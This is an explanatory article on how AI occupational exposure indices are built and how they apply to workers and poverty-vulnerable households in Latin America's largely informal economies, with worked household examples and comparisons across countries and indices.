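# AI exposure and the risk of poverty in Latin America's informal economies

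## Which households are vulnerable, and how do they earn a living?

Exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which AI could technically perform, or help perform, the tasks of a job. Economists usually estimate it for whole occupations, such as bookkeeper or bricklayer, by scoring the tasks involved, mostly from descriptions of American jobs. They then count how many people in a country work in each occupation. In recent years researchers have applied these scores to Latin America, where people earn their living quite differently. About half of the region's workers are informal, which roughly means that they work for themselves or in tiny businesses, or have no social security rights. About a third of people in the region live above the poverty line but close enough to it that a lost job or a pay cut could push their family below it.

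Discussions of AI and work often confuse several distinct concepts. A task is one piece of work, such as entering an invoice into an accounting system. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks that statistical offices classify under the same code. Exposure refers only to what AI could do with those tasks, so a highly exposed occupation may not change for years. Adoption is the actual use of AI by workers and firms. Displacement is the loss of a job because AI does its work. It does not necessarily lower household income, because the worker may find another job and other people at home may bring in money.

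Estimates differ a great deal depending on whether researchers count exposure to AI, possible full automation or actual adoption. *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work), estimates that 26 to 38% of the region's jobs are exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only 2 to 5% could be fully automated with the tools available at the time of the study. The World Bank's *América Latina y el Caribe se mantiene estable* (2026) puts the median share of working-age adults who say they use generative AI at 17%, about half the rate in the United States and Canada. Firms in the region have adopted AI widely but rarely build it into their core operations.

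It is still unclear whether exposure scores based on American job descriptions can identify the workers in these economies whose jobs or pay AI will change, and the households that would become poor as a result. The World Bank's *Quantifying the Jobs Potential of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) gives one reason for doubt, which is that researchers still lack good data on how the tasks in the same type of job vary between countries.

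### Informal work

Economists define informal work in two ways. Under the productive definition, workers are informal if they are self-employed, work for a wage in a firm of five people or fewer, or do unpaid work in a family business. Under the legal definition, workers are informal if their jobs carry no social security rights, which most surveys check by asking about a pension.

An electrician who works alone and pays into the pension system every month is informal by the productive definition, because she is self-employed, but formal by the legal one, because she has pension rights. If she then takes an off-the-books job with a construction company of 200 people, she becomes formal by the productive definition and informal by the legal one. Her tasks may be the same in both jobs, and her exposure score would be too, because the score is assigned to the occupation.

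Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, compared household surveys from 14 Latin American countries with the main US survey. Under the productive definition, an average of 52.2% of Latin American workers are informal, against 13.3% in the US. The share ranges from 28.9% in Chile to 74.7% in Bolivia. Self-employment accounts for much of the gap with the US, at 30.1% of workers in the region against 6.3% in the US. In Mexico, however, only about 14% of workers are self-employed. Since no country in the sample has a lower informal share than Chile, at least another 15% of Mexican workers must be in very small firms or unpaid family work. The surveys were conducted between 2018 and 2023 (Mexico's in 2018), so the averages mix years before and after the pandemic.

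A more recent figure is somewhat lower. According to Estado de Minas' *Condições de trabalho na América Latina melhoraram pouco em três décadas* (2026), the Inter-American Development Bank found that 46% of Latin American workers were self-employed or worked in microenterprises in 2024. The two figures may differ because they cover different years or countries, or weight countries differently. By either figure, close to half of the region's workers have little capital and few colleagues.

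Many of these households earn a living by selling things. Sales work occupies 13.2% of workers in the surveys that Ciaschi and colleagues used, more than professional jobs (10.1%) and twice as many as clerical jobs (6.5%). Another 21% do elementary work such as cleaning, farm labour or carrying loads. According to the Inter-American Development Bank report, real earnings grew by 18% over thirty years, about half the pace of rich countries. The bank's economists estimate that it takes nearly four workers in the region to produce what one produces in the US. Some people choose self-employment partly for its flexibility and the control it gives them over their work, according to the World Bank's *Latin America and the Caribbean Economic Update* (2026), though most of their businesses don't grow.

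### The poverty line and the band above it

The World Bank uses several poverty lines because what counts as poor differs between countries such as Malawi and Mexico. For upper-middle-income countries, which include most of Latin America's large economies, the line is $8.30 per person per day. This amount is in purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries, so a person living on $8.30 a day can buy about what that amount would have bought in the US in 2021.

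Until June 2025 the line was $6.85, in 2017 prices. The World Bank raised it after new price comparisons became available and a number of countries updated their national lines. The Bank's *Regional Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025) reported that the change raised the region's measured poverty rate for 2023 from 25.1% to 27.9%, which added about 17 million people to the count of the poor. Some studies of AI and poverty still use the older line. Ciaschi and colleagues, for instance, separate poor from non-poor workers at $6.85.

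The vulnerable band runs from the poverty line, $8.30, to $17, where the middle class begins. People in it are not poor, but they have a substantial chance of becoming poor. The upper edge comes from a method that López-Calva and Ortiz-Juarez set out in 2014. *A vulnerability approach to the definition of the middle class* defines the middle class as people who are reasonably safe from poverty, and measures that safety by following the same households over time.

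In outline, researchers use panel surveys, which interview the same households in successive years, to identify non-poor households that have become poor by the second interview. They estimate how the probability of falling into poverty depends on household characteristics, then find the income level associated with a probability of 10%. This method first gave a line of $10 a day in 2005 prices, using data from Chile, Mexico and Peru. For the current line, the Bank used one-year panels from Argentina, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador and Peru, and rounded the average of $17.1 to $17.

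The choice of 10% is a judgement. The Bank kept it because about one in ten non-poor households in those five countries falls into poverty within a year (8% in Argentina and the Dominican Republic, 10% in Brazil, 17% in El Salvador and Peru). The income that goes with a 10% risk also varies by country. It is $14.9 in El Salvador and $19.2 in Argentina, so a Salvadoran family on $16 counts as vulnerable by the single regional line but would count as middle class by its own country's. The vulnerable band is also wide enough to include both a family on $8.50 and a family on $16.50, although the first could fall into poverty after one bad month. Prieto Suarez (2024), in *Degrees of vulnerability to poverty*, dealt with this for Chile by drawing two lines instead of one, to separate people at high, moderate and low risk.

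The World Bank estimates that in 2025, 25.2% of people in the region were poor, 32.0% were vulnerable and 42.8% were middle class. The middle-class share is the highest on record, and Salazar (2026) still used that figure in November 2026, in *Classe média sobe a 42,8% na América Latina*. The vulnerable share has barely changed for a decade. The fuller profiles below also come from the World Bank and refer to 2024 unless the row gives another year.

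| Percent | Poor (under $8.30) | Vulnerable ($8.30–$17) | Middle class (over $17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of population | 25.5 | 32.2 | 42.3 |
| Share of population, 2025 estimate | 25.2 | 32.0 | 42.8 |
| Workers who are informal (legal definition) | 83.4 | 58.6 | 32.4 |
| Labour force working for a wage | 42.5 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Labour force self-employed | 31.5 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| People under 15 | 36.0 | 24.7 | 12.9 |
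| People with at least secondary schooling | 40.4 | 54.4 | 70.0 |

Nearly two thirds of the labour force in vulnerable households work for a wage, yet only 41.4% of workers in these households have formal jobs. Even if employees held all of those formal jobs, about a third of employees would still have no work pension. Earners in vulnerable households are therefore more likely to be employees than street vendors, and quite often their employers pay no contributions for them.

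Countries differ widely here too. Only 20.4% of Uruguayans are vulnerable, and 73.7% are middle class. In Peru the figures are 39.4% and 24.4%.

Poverty rates from other organisations do not belong in the same series as the World Bank's. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or Cepal in Spanish) sets a separate line for each country based on the local cost of basic needs. Its newest figure, which Esquivel Sarría (2026) reported in *Cepal*, is 24.4%, or 156 million people, down 1.1 points from 2024. Its 2024 rate was therefore 25.5%, which matches the World Bank's only by coincidence. Labels can also mislead. The Bank's worldwide report for 2026, as Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) described it, starts the "global middle class" at $8.30 a day, so a family on $10 is middle class in that report but vulnerable in the regional one.

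### One household, several incomes

Poverty lines apply to households, whereas exposure scores apply to jobs. To decide whether someone is poor, statisticians add up everything the household receives and divide by the number of people in it:

income per person = (all earnings + all other income) ÷ number of members

Other income includes pensions, government transfers, money from relatives abroad and, for families who own their home, an estimate of the rent they would otherwise pay. Everyone in the household gets the same result, including members who earn nothing, such as children. Many households have both formal and informal earners, so a worker's own status is a poor guide to the family's security.

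Suppose the self-employed electrician has two children and a husband who works as a clerk at an insurance company. Averaged over every day of the month, she earns $16 a day and he earns $22, in PPP dollars. They have no other income, so the household has $38 a day, or $9.50 per person, which is $1.20 above the poverty line. The household is vulnerable and, by the productive definition, has one informal and one formal earner.

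| What happens to the clerk | Household income per day | Per person | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $38.00 | $9.50 | Vulnerable |
| He keeps the job at three quarters of the pay | $32.50 | $8.13 | Poor |
| He loses it and finds informal work at half the pay | $27.00 | $6.75 | Poor |
| He loses it and finds nothing | $16.00 | $4.00 | Poor |

A family of four needs $33.20 a day to stay out of poverty, so this one can lose $4.80, or 22% of the clerk's wage. A larger pay cut would make the whole family poor, even if he kept his job and the electrician's work did not change. Without children, the same couple would start at $19 a day each, in the middle class, and would fall to $8 each, just under the poverty line, if he lost his job and found no other work.

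The two earners in this couple would also have very different AI exposure scores. On an International Labour Organization index of exposure to generative AI that runs from 0 to 1, Ciaschi and colleagues give general and keyboard clerks an average score of 0.70, the highest of any group, and electrical trades workers 0.17. Any change to the clerk's job would affect all four people in the household.

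The World Bank followed households in the same five countries from one year to the next between 2021 and 2023. Among households that were not already poor, those whose head lost a job were 15.7 percentage points more likely to fall into poverty than those whose head was out of work in both years. Because that comparison group probably includes many pensioners, it is more useful to compare losing a job with keeping one. Households whose head kept a job at the same skill level were 6.4 points less likely to fall into poverty than the group out of work in both years, so the gap between losing a job and keeping it is about 22 points. The same calculation gives a gap of about 14 points in Argentina and 23 in Brazil. A move to a lower-skilled job added only 2.2 points. The Bank points out that these are correlations. An illness, for example, might make someone lose a job and also use up the family's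 savings.

An increase of 22 points is large, but it suggests that most non-poor families whose head loses a job stay above the poverty line, at least for the first year. The Bank thinks the effect is not larger because many people who leave a job move from one low-quality job to another, so the family loses little. The pattern could also arise because families pool several incomes. The Bank's estimates account for household size, the number of children and whether the head has a partner, but not for how many household members earn an income.

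## How is a job's exposure to AI measured?

The clerk's score of 0.70 and the electrician's 0.17 come from one of several exposure indices, and other indices score the same two jobs differently. The indices are all built in much the same way. Researchers start from a written description of an occupation, usually a list of its tasks or of the abilities it requires. People or a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) then judge to what extent AI can handle each item, and the researchers average the judgements into one score.

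Most of the descriptions come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 1,000 American occupations that draws on worker surveys and expert assessments. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) cites a review of twelve exposure studies, most of which relied on O*NET. The main alternative is ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which has a shorter task list for each occupation. Latin American household surveys use ISCO-08 codes or national codes that researchers can convert to ISCO-08.

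| Index | Job descriptions | Who judges | What the score expresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIOE (2021) | O*NET abilities | People recruited online | How closely a job's abilities relate to ten uses of AI |
| C-AIOE (2023) | O*NET abilities, working conditions and training | As for the AIOE; the researchers chose the conditions | The AIOE, lowered where AI is likely to help the worker |
| Eloundou scores (2023) | O*NET tasks | People and GPT-4 | Share of tasks that AI could cut to half the time |
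| GBB (2023) | ISCO-08 tasks | GPT-4 | Average automation potential of the tasks |
| GENOE (2024) | O*NET tasks | GPT-4o | Likelihood that AI replaces the occupation |
| ILO–NASK (2025) | ISCO-08 tasks, with Polish tasks as a reference | Polish workers, experts and AI models | Average automation potential of the tasks, and its spread |

### Abilities: the AIOE and C-AIOE

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They began with ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognising instruments in recordings (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025, *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*). People recruited online rated how closely each application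 relates to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET. Oral comprehension, for example, got 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI is the sum of its ten ratings, which could in theory range from 0 to 10.

An occupation's score is the weighted average of these ability scores:

AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ)

Here A is the exposure of ability j, L is how prevalent that ability is in occupation i, and I is how important it is there. Suppose jobs used only two abilities, oral comprehension and static strength (needed to lift a heavy box). Lewandowski and colleagues give their exposures as 0.67 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6.7 and 2.8 out of ten. An office job with a combined weight (L × I) of 16 for comprehension and 1 for strength would score 6.5. A loading job with weights of 6 and 16 would score 3.9. Actual scores are much closer together,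 between about 5 and 7, because every occupation uses many abilities, and most jobs share many of them.

The AIOE has no meaningful zero because every ability has some positive relation to AI. Even a job that required only static strength would score 2.8. A score of 5.33 for cleaners therefore does not mean that AI can do half of a cleaner's work. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) stress in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* that the index can only rank occupations. To count exposed workers, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is the median occupation, half of all occupations count as exposed, regardless of what AI can do.

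The AIOE also leaves open whether AI would replace the worker or help. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar scores, although a court is much less likely to accept a machine than a sales department is. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore built a second number, θ (theta), for how likely AI is to complement the people in an occupation. It is the average of six components, all taken from O*NET:

- communication (face-to-face discussion, public speaking)
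- responsibility (for outcomes, for other people's health)
- physical conditions (outdoor work, closeness to other people)
- criticality (consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions)
- routine, scored so that less automated and less structured work gets a higher value
- skills, meaning O*NET's five-step scale of education, training and experience

They divide the average by 100, so that θ lies between 0 and 1, and use it to lower the AIOE:

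C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θmin))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ, 0.31, and keep their whole AIOE. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, and lose 47% of theirs. At the median θ of 0.58, the reduction is 27%. The adjusted score is closer to a measure of replacement risk, but it depends on the researchers' choice of 11 of O*NET's 57 working conditions and on equal weights for the six components. When they dropped one component at a time, no single component drove the results. They also concede that people may come to trust AI with more responsibility, which would make the adjustment less suitable.

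### Time saved: the Eloundou scores

In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality. Their rubric, reproduced in *AI and the Increase of Productivity and Labor Inequality in Latin America* (Azuara, Ripani and Torres, 2024), puts a task in class E0 if the answer is no, in E1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, and in E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model. Human raters applied the rubric to general work activities, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, applied it to individual tasks. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly.

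The team then computed three versions of each occupation's score:

α = E1  
β = E1 + 0.5 × E2  
ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, three of them in E1, four in E2 and three in E0, has an α of 0.3, a β of 0.5 and a ζ of 0.7. Most later studies use β. The best-known result from these ratings is that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half exposed.

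The rubric's 50% threshold and its half weight on E2 are both conventions. Eloundou and colleagues chose the threshold because raters could easily understand it. Under this rule, a task that AI shortens by 45% doesn't count, while one that it shortens by 50% counts in full. The weight on E2 matters more. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can determine the right weight, because it reflects how much to count software today that nobody has built yet.

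### Automation potential: GBB and ILO–NASK

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond published the GBB index at the ILO in 2023. They had GPT-4 score each of the 3,123 tasks that ISCO-08 lists for 436 occupations, from 0 if AI cannot do the task to 1 if AI can do it with no human involved. An occupation's score is the simple average of its task scores.

The GBB index is easier to apply in Latin America than the AIOE, the C-AIOE or GENOE. Ciaschi and colleagues explain that its scores attach directly to ISCO-08 codes, while the other three first need a crosswalk, a table that matches American occupation codes to international ones.

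Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond also looked at how much scores varied within each occupation. If the average was high and the scores were close together, they classed the occupation as having automation potential, because AI could do most of the job. If the average was low but the scores varied widely, they classed it as having augmentation potential, because AI could take over some tasks while the worker did the rest. They called a large group in between "the big unknown".

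In 2025 the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute (NASK) rebuilt the index, as described in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The team drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from Poland's official classification, which lists 29,753, about ten times as many as ISCO-08. They asked 1,640 employed Poles to each rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group on a scale of 0 to 100. Experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks. Where they disagreed with the workers, the team used two AI models (GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5) to propose a compromise between the two scores. An AI model then rated the ISCO-08 tasks using the adjusted scores as a reference, and the researchers checked the largest changes from 2023 by hand.

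The workers' answers influenced the final scores less than the survey's size suggests. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5% of the tasks they did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. They gave one welding task an average score of 0.43, but the experts gave it 0.05, which became the final score. For drawing up a household budget, the workers' 0.37 was replaced by the experts' 0.64. In all six examples of large revisions that the team published, the final score is closer to the experts' number than to the workers'. The survey still added a first judgement from people who know the trade, which the GBB index lacked.

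The team then sorts occupations by each one's average task score (μ) and standard deviation (σ), which measures how far its task scores typically lie from that average. Occupations in any of the four "gradients" count as exposed.

| Category | Average task score | Condition on the spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient 4 | μ at least 0.6 | μ − σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to under 0.6 | Always met |
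| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to under 0.5 | μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ under 0.4 | μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ under 0.5 | μ + σ above 0.4 but under 0.5 |
| Not exposed | All others | |

In gradient 4, even the lower-scoring tasks tend to be above 0.5, so this is the group with automation potential. It contains 13 occupations, mostly clerical ones such as data entry clerks, typists and bookkeepers. Gradient 1 is close to the older idea of augmentation potential. The spread of an occupation's task scores can matter more than their average. An occupation with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.20 counts as exposed because the two add up to 0.55, while one with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.03 does not because they add up to only 0.48.

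The printed rules also have a gap. An occupation with an average score of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20 is too uneven for gradient 4, and its average is too high for gradient 3. Taken literally, the rules would class it as unexposed, which cannot be the intention.

Every task has the same weight, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish classification records how much time workers spend on each task. A task that a clerk does for five hours a day counts the same as one she does once a month.

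### Replacement: GENOE

Benítez-Rueda and Parrado (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, criticise indices that score tasks or abilities in isolation. A journalist and a technical writer both edit text, but the journalist's editing is closely tied to investigating and judging what is news. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado also doubt the C-AIOE's assumption that more education automatically makes AI easier to work with. To build their own index, GENOE, they give GPT-4o the name and full O*NET task list of an American occupation and ask how likely AI is to replace that occupation within one, five and ten years.

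They repeated this "synthetic survey" 100 times for every occupation, each time in a fresh session and with a randomly chosen temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The score is the mean of the 100 answers. Across 759 occupations, the average score is 0.28 for one year, 0.38 for five and 0.44 for ten. Telephone operators have a one-year score of 0.92, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons 0.04.

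The 100 answers for an occupation differ very little, so the index is precise. That doesn't show it is accurate, because the answers all come from one model rather than from 100 experts. As a check, Benítez-Rueda and Parrado had GPT-4o replace the human raters of the AIOE, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce this kind of human rating, although the published AIOE may well have been in GPT-4o's training data.

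The scores depend on how the question is asked. The five-year average rose from 0.38 to 0.56 when the model rated tasks one by one, but only to 0.42 when it was told to ignore ethical, regulatory and social obstacles. Most of the gap between job and task scores therefore seems to come from looking at the job as a whole, and relatively little from law or ethics. GENOE is also the only one of these indices based on a direct question about replacement, so it comes closest to a forecast of displacement, but its authors warn against reading the scores as job losses.

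### A clerk and a cleaner on four scales

Ciaschi and colleagues compare four of the indices across 40 broad occupational groups. They averaged the detailed scores, weighted by employment, within each of the seven countries whose surveys have detailed occupation codes, then averaged the seven results. Their GENOE values average 0.30, which suggests they used the one-year version. The last two rows of the table below show where each group falls between the lowest and highest of the 40.

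| | AIOE | C-AIOE | GENOE | GBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General and keyboard clerks | 6.40 | 5.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 5.33 | 4.50 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Lowest of 40 groups | 5.33 | 3.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Highest of 40 groups | 6.60 | 5.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Clerks' position (0 = lowest, 100 = highest) | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cleaners' position | 0 | 41 | 24 | 2 |

Clerks are more than six times as exposed as cleaners on the GBB index, but only 20% more exposed on the AIOE. The AIOE difference is small in percentage terms because the scale starts far from zero, even though cleaners have the lowest score of all 40 groups and clerks are near the top. GENOE's 0.68 and GBB's 0.70 are not directly comparable, because the first is the likelihood that AI replaces the occupation and the second is the average automation potential of its tasks.

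The C-AIOE uses the same units as the AIOE, so these two columns can be compared. The adjustment lowers the clerks' score by 13% and the cleaners' by 16%. Chief executives and senior officials start slightly above the clerks, at 6.46, but their score falls by 37%, to 4.08.

Researchers often standardise the indices by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that all of them have the same units. This makes the numbers easier to compare, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the AIOE and the Eloundou scores still differ in the technology they cover.

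### How far the indices agree

The table shows the correlations between the four indices that Ciaschi and colleagues use. A value of 1 would mean that two indices have an exact positive linear relationship across occupations, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| | AIOE | C-AIOE | GENOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-AIOE | 0.44 | | |
| GENOE | 0.03 | 0.64 | |
| GBB | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

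The AIOE and GBB agree fairly well because both measure the overlap between AI and the content of the work, regardless of whether anyone would let AI take over. Their correlation is 0.71, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. GENOE and the C-AIOE agree more closely, since both give lower scores to jobs with a lot of responsibility or human contact.

The AIOE and GENOE have a correlation of 0.03, so an occupation's score on one barely helps predict its score on the other. Chief executives and senior officials, for example, are near the top of the AIOE because their work consists of reading, talking and reasoning, but their GENOE score is only 0.17. Stationary machine operators have one of the lower AIOE scores, 5.60, but the fourth-highest GENOE of the 40, at 0.53.

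GPT-4o appears to have judged machine operators partly on robots and ordinary automation. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado asked it about technologies other than AI, the answers correlated at 0.95 with the main index. GENOE therefore does not clearly separate AI from older machinery, and it is not enough on its own to show what AI in particular might do to factory workers.

Other comparisons find closer agreement between measures. Lewandowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the AIOE and the Eloundou scores across broad occupational groups in the US. Much of this kind of agreement may come from the easy distinction between office work and physical work, where AI can do less. *What Jobs Can AI Learn? (2026)* presents new task scores that correlate with the Eloundou β at 0.91 to 0.92. When physical tasks are left out, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43, so the measures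 agree much less about which office tasks AI can do.

Whether street vendors count as exposed to AI depends on the index, which matters a great deal in economies where so many people earn a living by selling. Street vendors and related workers score 6.16 on the AIOE, slightly above other sales workers at 6.11 and above the average of all groups. Their GBB score is 0.22, below the average and well under the 0.38 of other sales workers.

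### Old scores and new ones

Progress in AI affects the indices differently. The AIOE formula does not take into account how good AI is. Raters judged, for example, whether translation is related to oral comprehension, and their answer would be the same for bad translation software as for perfect software. But the list of applications is dated, since it gives strategy games and instrument recognition as much weight as language modelling. Felten and his co-authors adjusted the index for generative AI in 2023, but according to Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, this did not change the exposure of occupations very much.

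The Eloundou and GBB scores go out of date faster, because they record judgments by GPT-4 and human raters of what a language model could do in early 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies were still using the Eloundou scores in 2026, when the best models scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on a general index of AI capabilities. This does not mean that 26% more tasks are exposed, and nobody knows how much exposure has changed as a result.

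Rerunning the old rubric with newer models doesn't solve the problem either. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues gave the Eloundou rubric to three newer models, average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The rubric may be part of the problem, because models' ratings can be quite close under a different one. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which used another rubric, the three 2026 models rated 17,951 occupation–task pairs, and their averages were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100.

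The average occupation's exposure score fell slightly, from 0.30 in the GBB index to 0.29 in the newer ILO–NASK index. Scores rose for web developers and database specialists as models became able to handle images, sound and software. They fell for clerical occupations because the 2023 scores for tasks such as taking meeting notes, some as high as 0.9, had assumed that AI would need hardly any human help, and two years of use had shown that it needed more. The ILO–NASK index is becoming outdated. It relies on AI models from late 2024, and its survey described tools that write, translate, program and make pictures, but not software that carries out a series of steps on its own.

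Mouchel and colleagues tried to build an index that others can update. Seven AI models with publicly available weights rate all 18,796 occupation–task pairs in O*NET, using recent news and research on each task. The ratings assume a 2026 AI system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. One version of the index adjusts the ratings to fit records of what people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do.

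This adjusted version counts fewer exposed workers than the Eloundou scores when tasks that need additional software get half weight, but more when those tasks get no weight. This suggests that newer models can help with more tasks through a chatbot alone, leaving fewer that need additional software. Whether measured exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on the weight given to these tasks, which is a matter of judgement.

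The records of Claude use come from a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, who matched anonymised conversations and other traffic to O*NET tasks. Observed use sounds like an escape from guesswork, but the formula for a task's score has three parts:

score = (at least 100 recorded uses: 1 or 0) × (Eloundou β at least 0.5: 1 or 0) × (a factor from 0.5 to 1, higher when Claude does the task rather than helps with it)

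If the 2023 ratings put a task in class E0, its score is zero however often people use Claude for it, so the measure cannot correct ratings that were too low. Zeros are also hard to interpret. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched have a positive score. AI may be unable to do the rest, or people may use other companies' tools for them, or may not have tried using AI for them yet.

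Usage-based scores also tend to be lower. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI (2026)* computes an average exposure of 14.5% from the Claude data, compared with 31.5% for the Eloundou scores. Occupations in the Claude data range from 5% to 62%. The paper then averages the Claude figures with similar ones from ChatGPT, which makes the result less dependent on one company's customers. Only about one in six working-age adults in the region reports using generative AI, so both sources mostly describe how people elsewhere work.

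These newer indices use updated judgements about AI but still apply them to O*NET's descriptions of American jobs. Ciaschi and colleagues' estimates for Latin America, published in late 2025, use indices from 2021 to 2024.

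## Which Latin American workers count as exposed?

To apply an index to a country, researchers give each worker in a household survey the score of that worker's occupation and average the scores. A bookkeeper in Lima gets the same score as a bookkeeper in Santiago, so the countries' averages differ only because their workers hold different jobs. Ciaschi and colleagues did this for 14 Latin American countries with the AIOE, C-AIOE, GBB and GENOE indexes. They assumed that AI will spread in the region much as it does in richer countries, which they admit is a simplification.

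### Countries

The mix of jobs varies a lot across the region. Professionals make up 18.7% of workers in Chile and 5.3% in Honduras. Clerical workers make up 11.9% in Argentina and 2.6% in Ecuador, where nearly half of all workers farm or do elementary work. The table shows how eight of the 14 countries rank, with 1 the most exposed.

| Country | AIOE | GBB | C-AIOE | GENOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
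| Chile | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Argentina | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Uruguay | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Mexico | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| El Salvador | 11 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Peru | 12 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Ecuador | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The AIOE and GBB indices rank the countries in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the correlation between the AIOE and GENOE is only 0.19. Chile drops from first on the AIOE to tenth on the C-AIOE because the share of its workers in occupations that AI is likely to complement is above the regional average. It ranks third on the GBB index but eleventh on GENOE. Chile has more workers in occupations that score high on the GBB index relative to GENOE, which may explain the gap, but Ciaschi and colleagues treat this explanation with caution because the two indices measure different things. Argentina stays near the top on every index, but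 its survey covers only towns and cities, so it includes hardly any farm workers. Ciaschi and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, since over 93% of Argentines live in urban areas.

The gaps between countries are also small. The average AIOE ranges from 5.80 in Ecuador to 5.98 in Chile, compared with 5.33 to 6.60 across the 40 occupational groups. Ciaschi and colleagues find a wider range across provinces than across countries, from 5.58 in the Ecuadorian Amazon to more than 6.05 in metropolitan Santiago.

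A country's high AI exposure rank doesn't reliably show how many families AI could push into poverty. Uruguay has a higher average GBB score than Peru (0.287 against 0.247), but about 39% of Peruvians live in the vulnerable band just above the poverty line, compared with 20% of Uruguayans.

### Sex, age, schooling and formality

Women have higher average scores than men on all four indices. On the GBB index, women average 0.310 and men 0.246, a gap of about a quarter. The gap is much wider among the most exposed jobs. *Cerca de tres millones de empleos en México tienen una exposición media* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis that México, ¿cómo vamos?, a Mexican economic observatory, presented in August 2026. It put 7.7% of working women in occupations with medium or high exposure to generative AI, against about 3% of men. The occupations at the top of the observatory's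 list, such as secretaries, receptionists, data entry clerks and telephone operators, employ many women.

Average exposure scores also hide much of the gap between women and men in international data, because they include the many workers of both sexes whose jobs AI barely affects. Gmyrek and colleagues, in their 2026 study for the ILO, estimate that about 10% of women and 6% of men in upper-middle-income countries work in gradients 3 and 4 of the ILO–NASK index, where the risk of automation is highest.

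Exposure rises steeply at the start of working life, peaks at age 27 for both sexes on the AIOE, and then declines slowly. Very young workers often begin in unskilled jobs, which have low scores. The later decline could mean that workers leave exposed jobs as they get older, or that younger generations, who have had more schooling, entered more office jobs. The surveys cover people of all ages at about the same time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Gmyrek and colleagues also find that young people are more likely to hold the jobs most open to automation. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 hold them, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65.

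Schooling makes a larger difference. Azuara and colleagues applied the β version of the Eloundou scores to Chile, Mexico and Peru. By the human ratings, Mexicans with no schooling have on average 15% of their tasks exposed, compared with 41% for those with postgraduate education. The pattern is much the same in Peru and Chile.

Formal workers score higher than informal workers on all four indices that Ciaschi and colleagues use, under both definitions of informality. Under the legal definition, the average GBB score is 0.317 for formal workers and 0.237 for informal ones. Ciaschi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many informal workers in farming, street vending and manual work. Azuara and colleagues, who also count anyone who contributes to social security as formal, find a much larger gap in Peru than in Chile. By the human ratings, an average of 32% of a formal worker's tasks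 are exposed in Peru, compared with 16% of an informal worker's. In Chile, the figures are 25% and 21%.

Self-employment matters less than these gaps might suggest. The average GBB score is 0.283 for employees and 0.257 for the self-employed. On GENOE, unpaid family workers have the highest average of any group, 0.292, slightly above employees. Many of them probably help in family shops, and sales work scores fairly high on GENOE.

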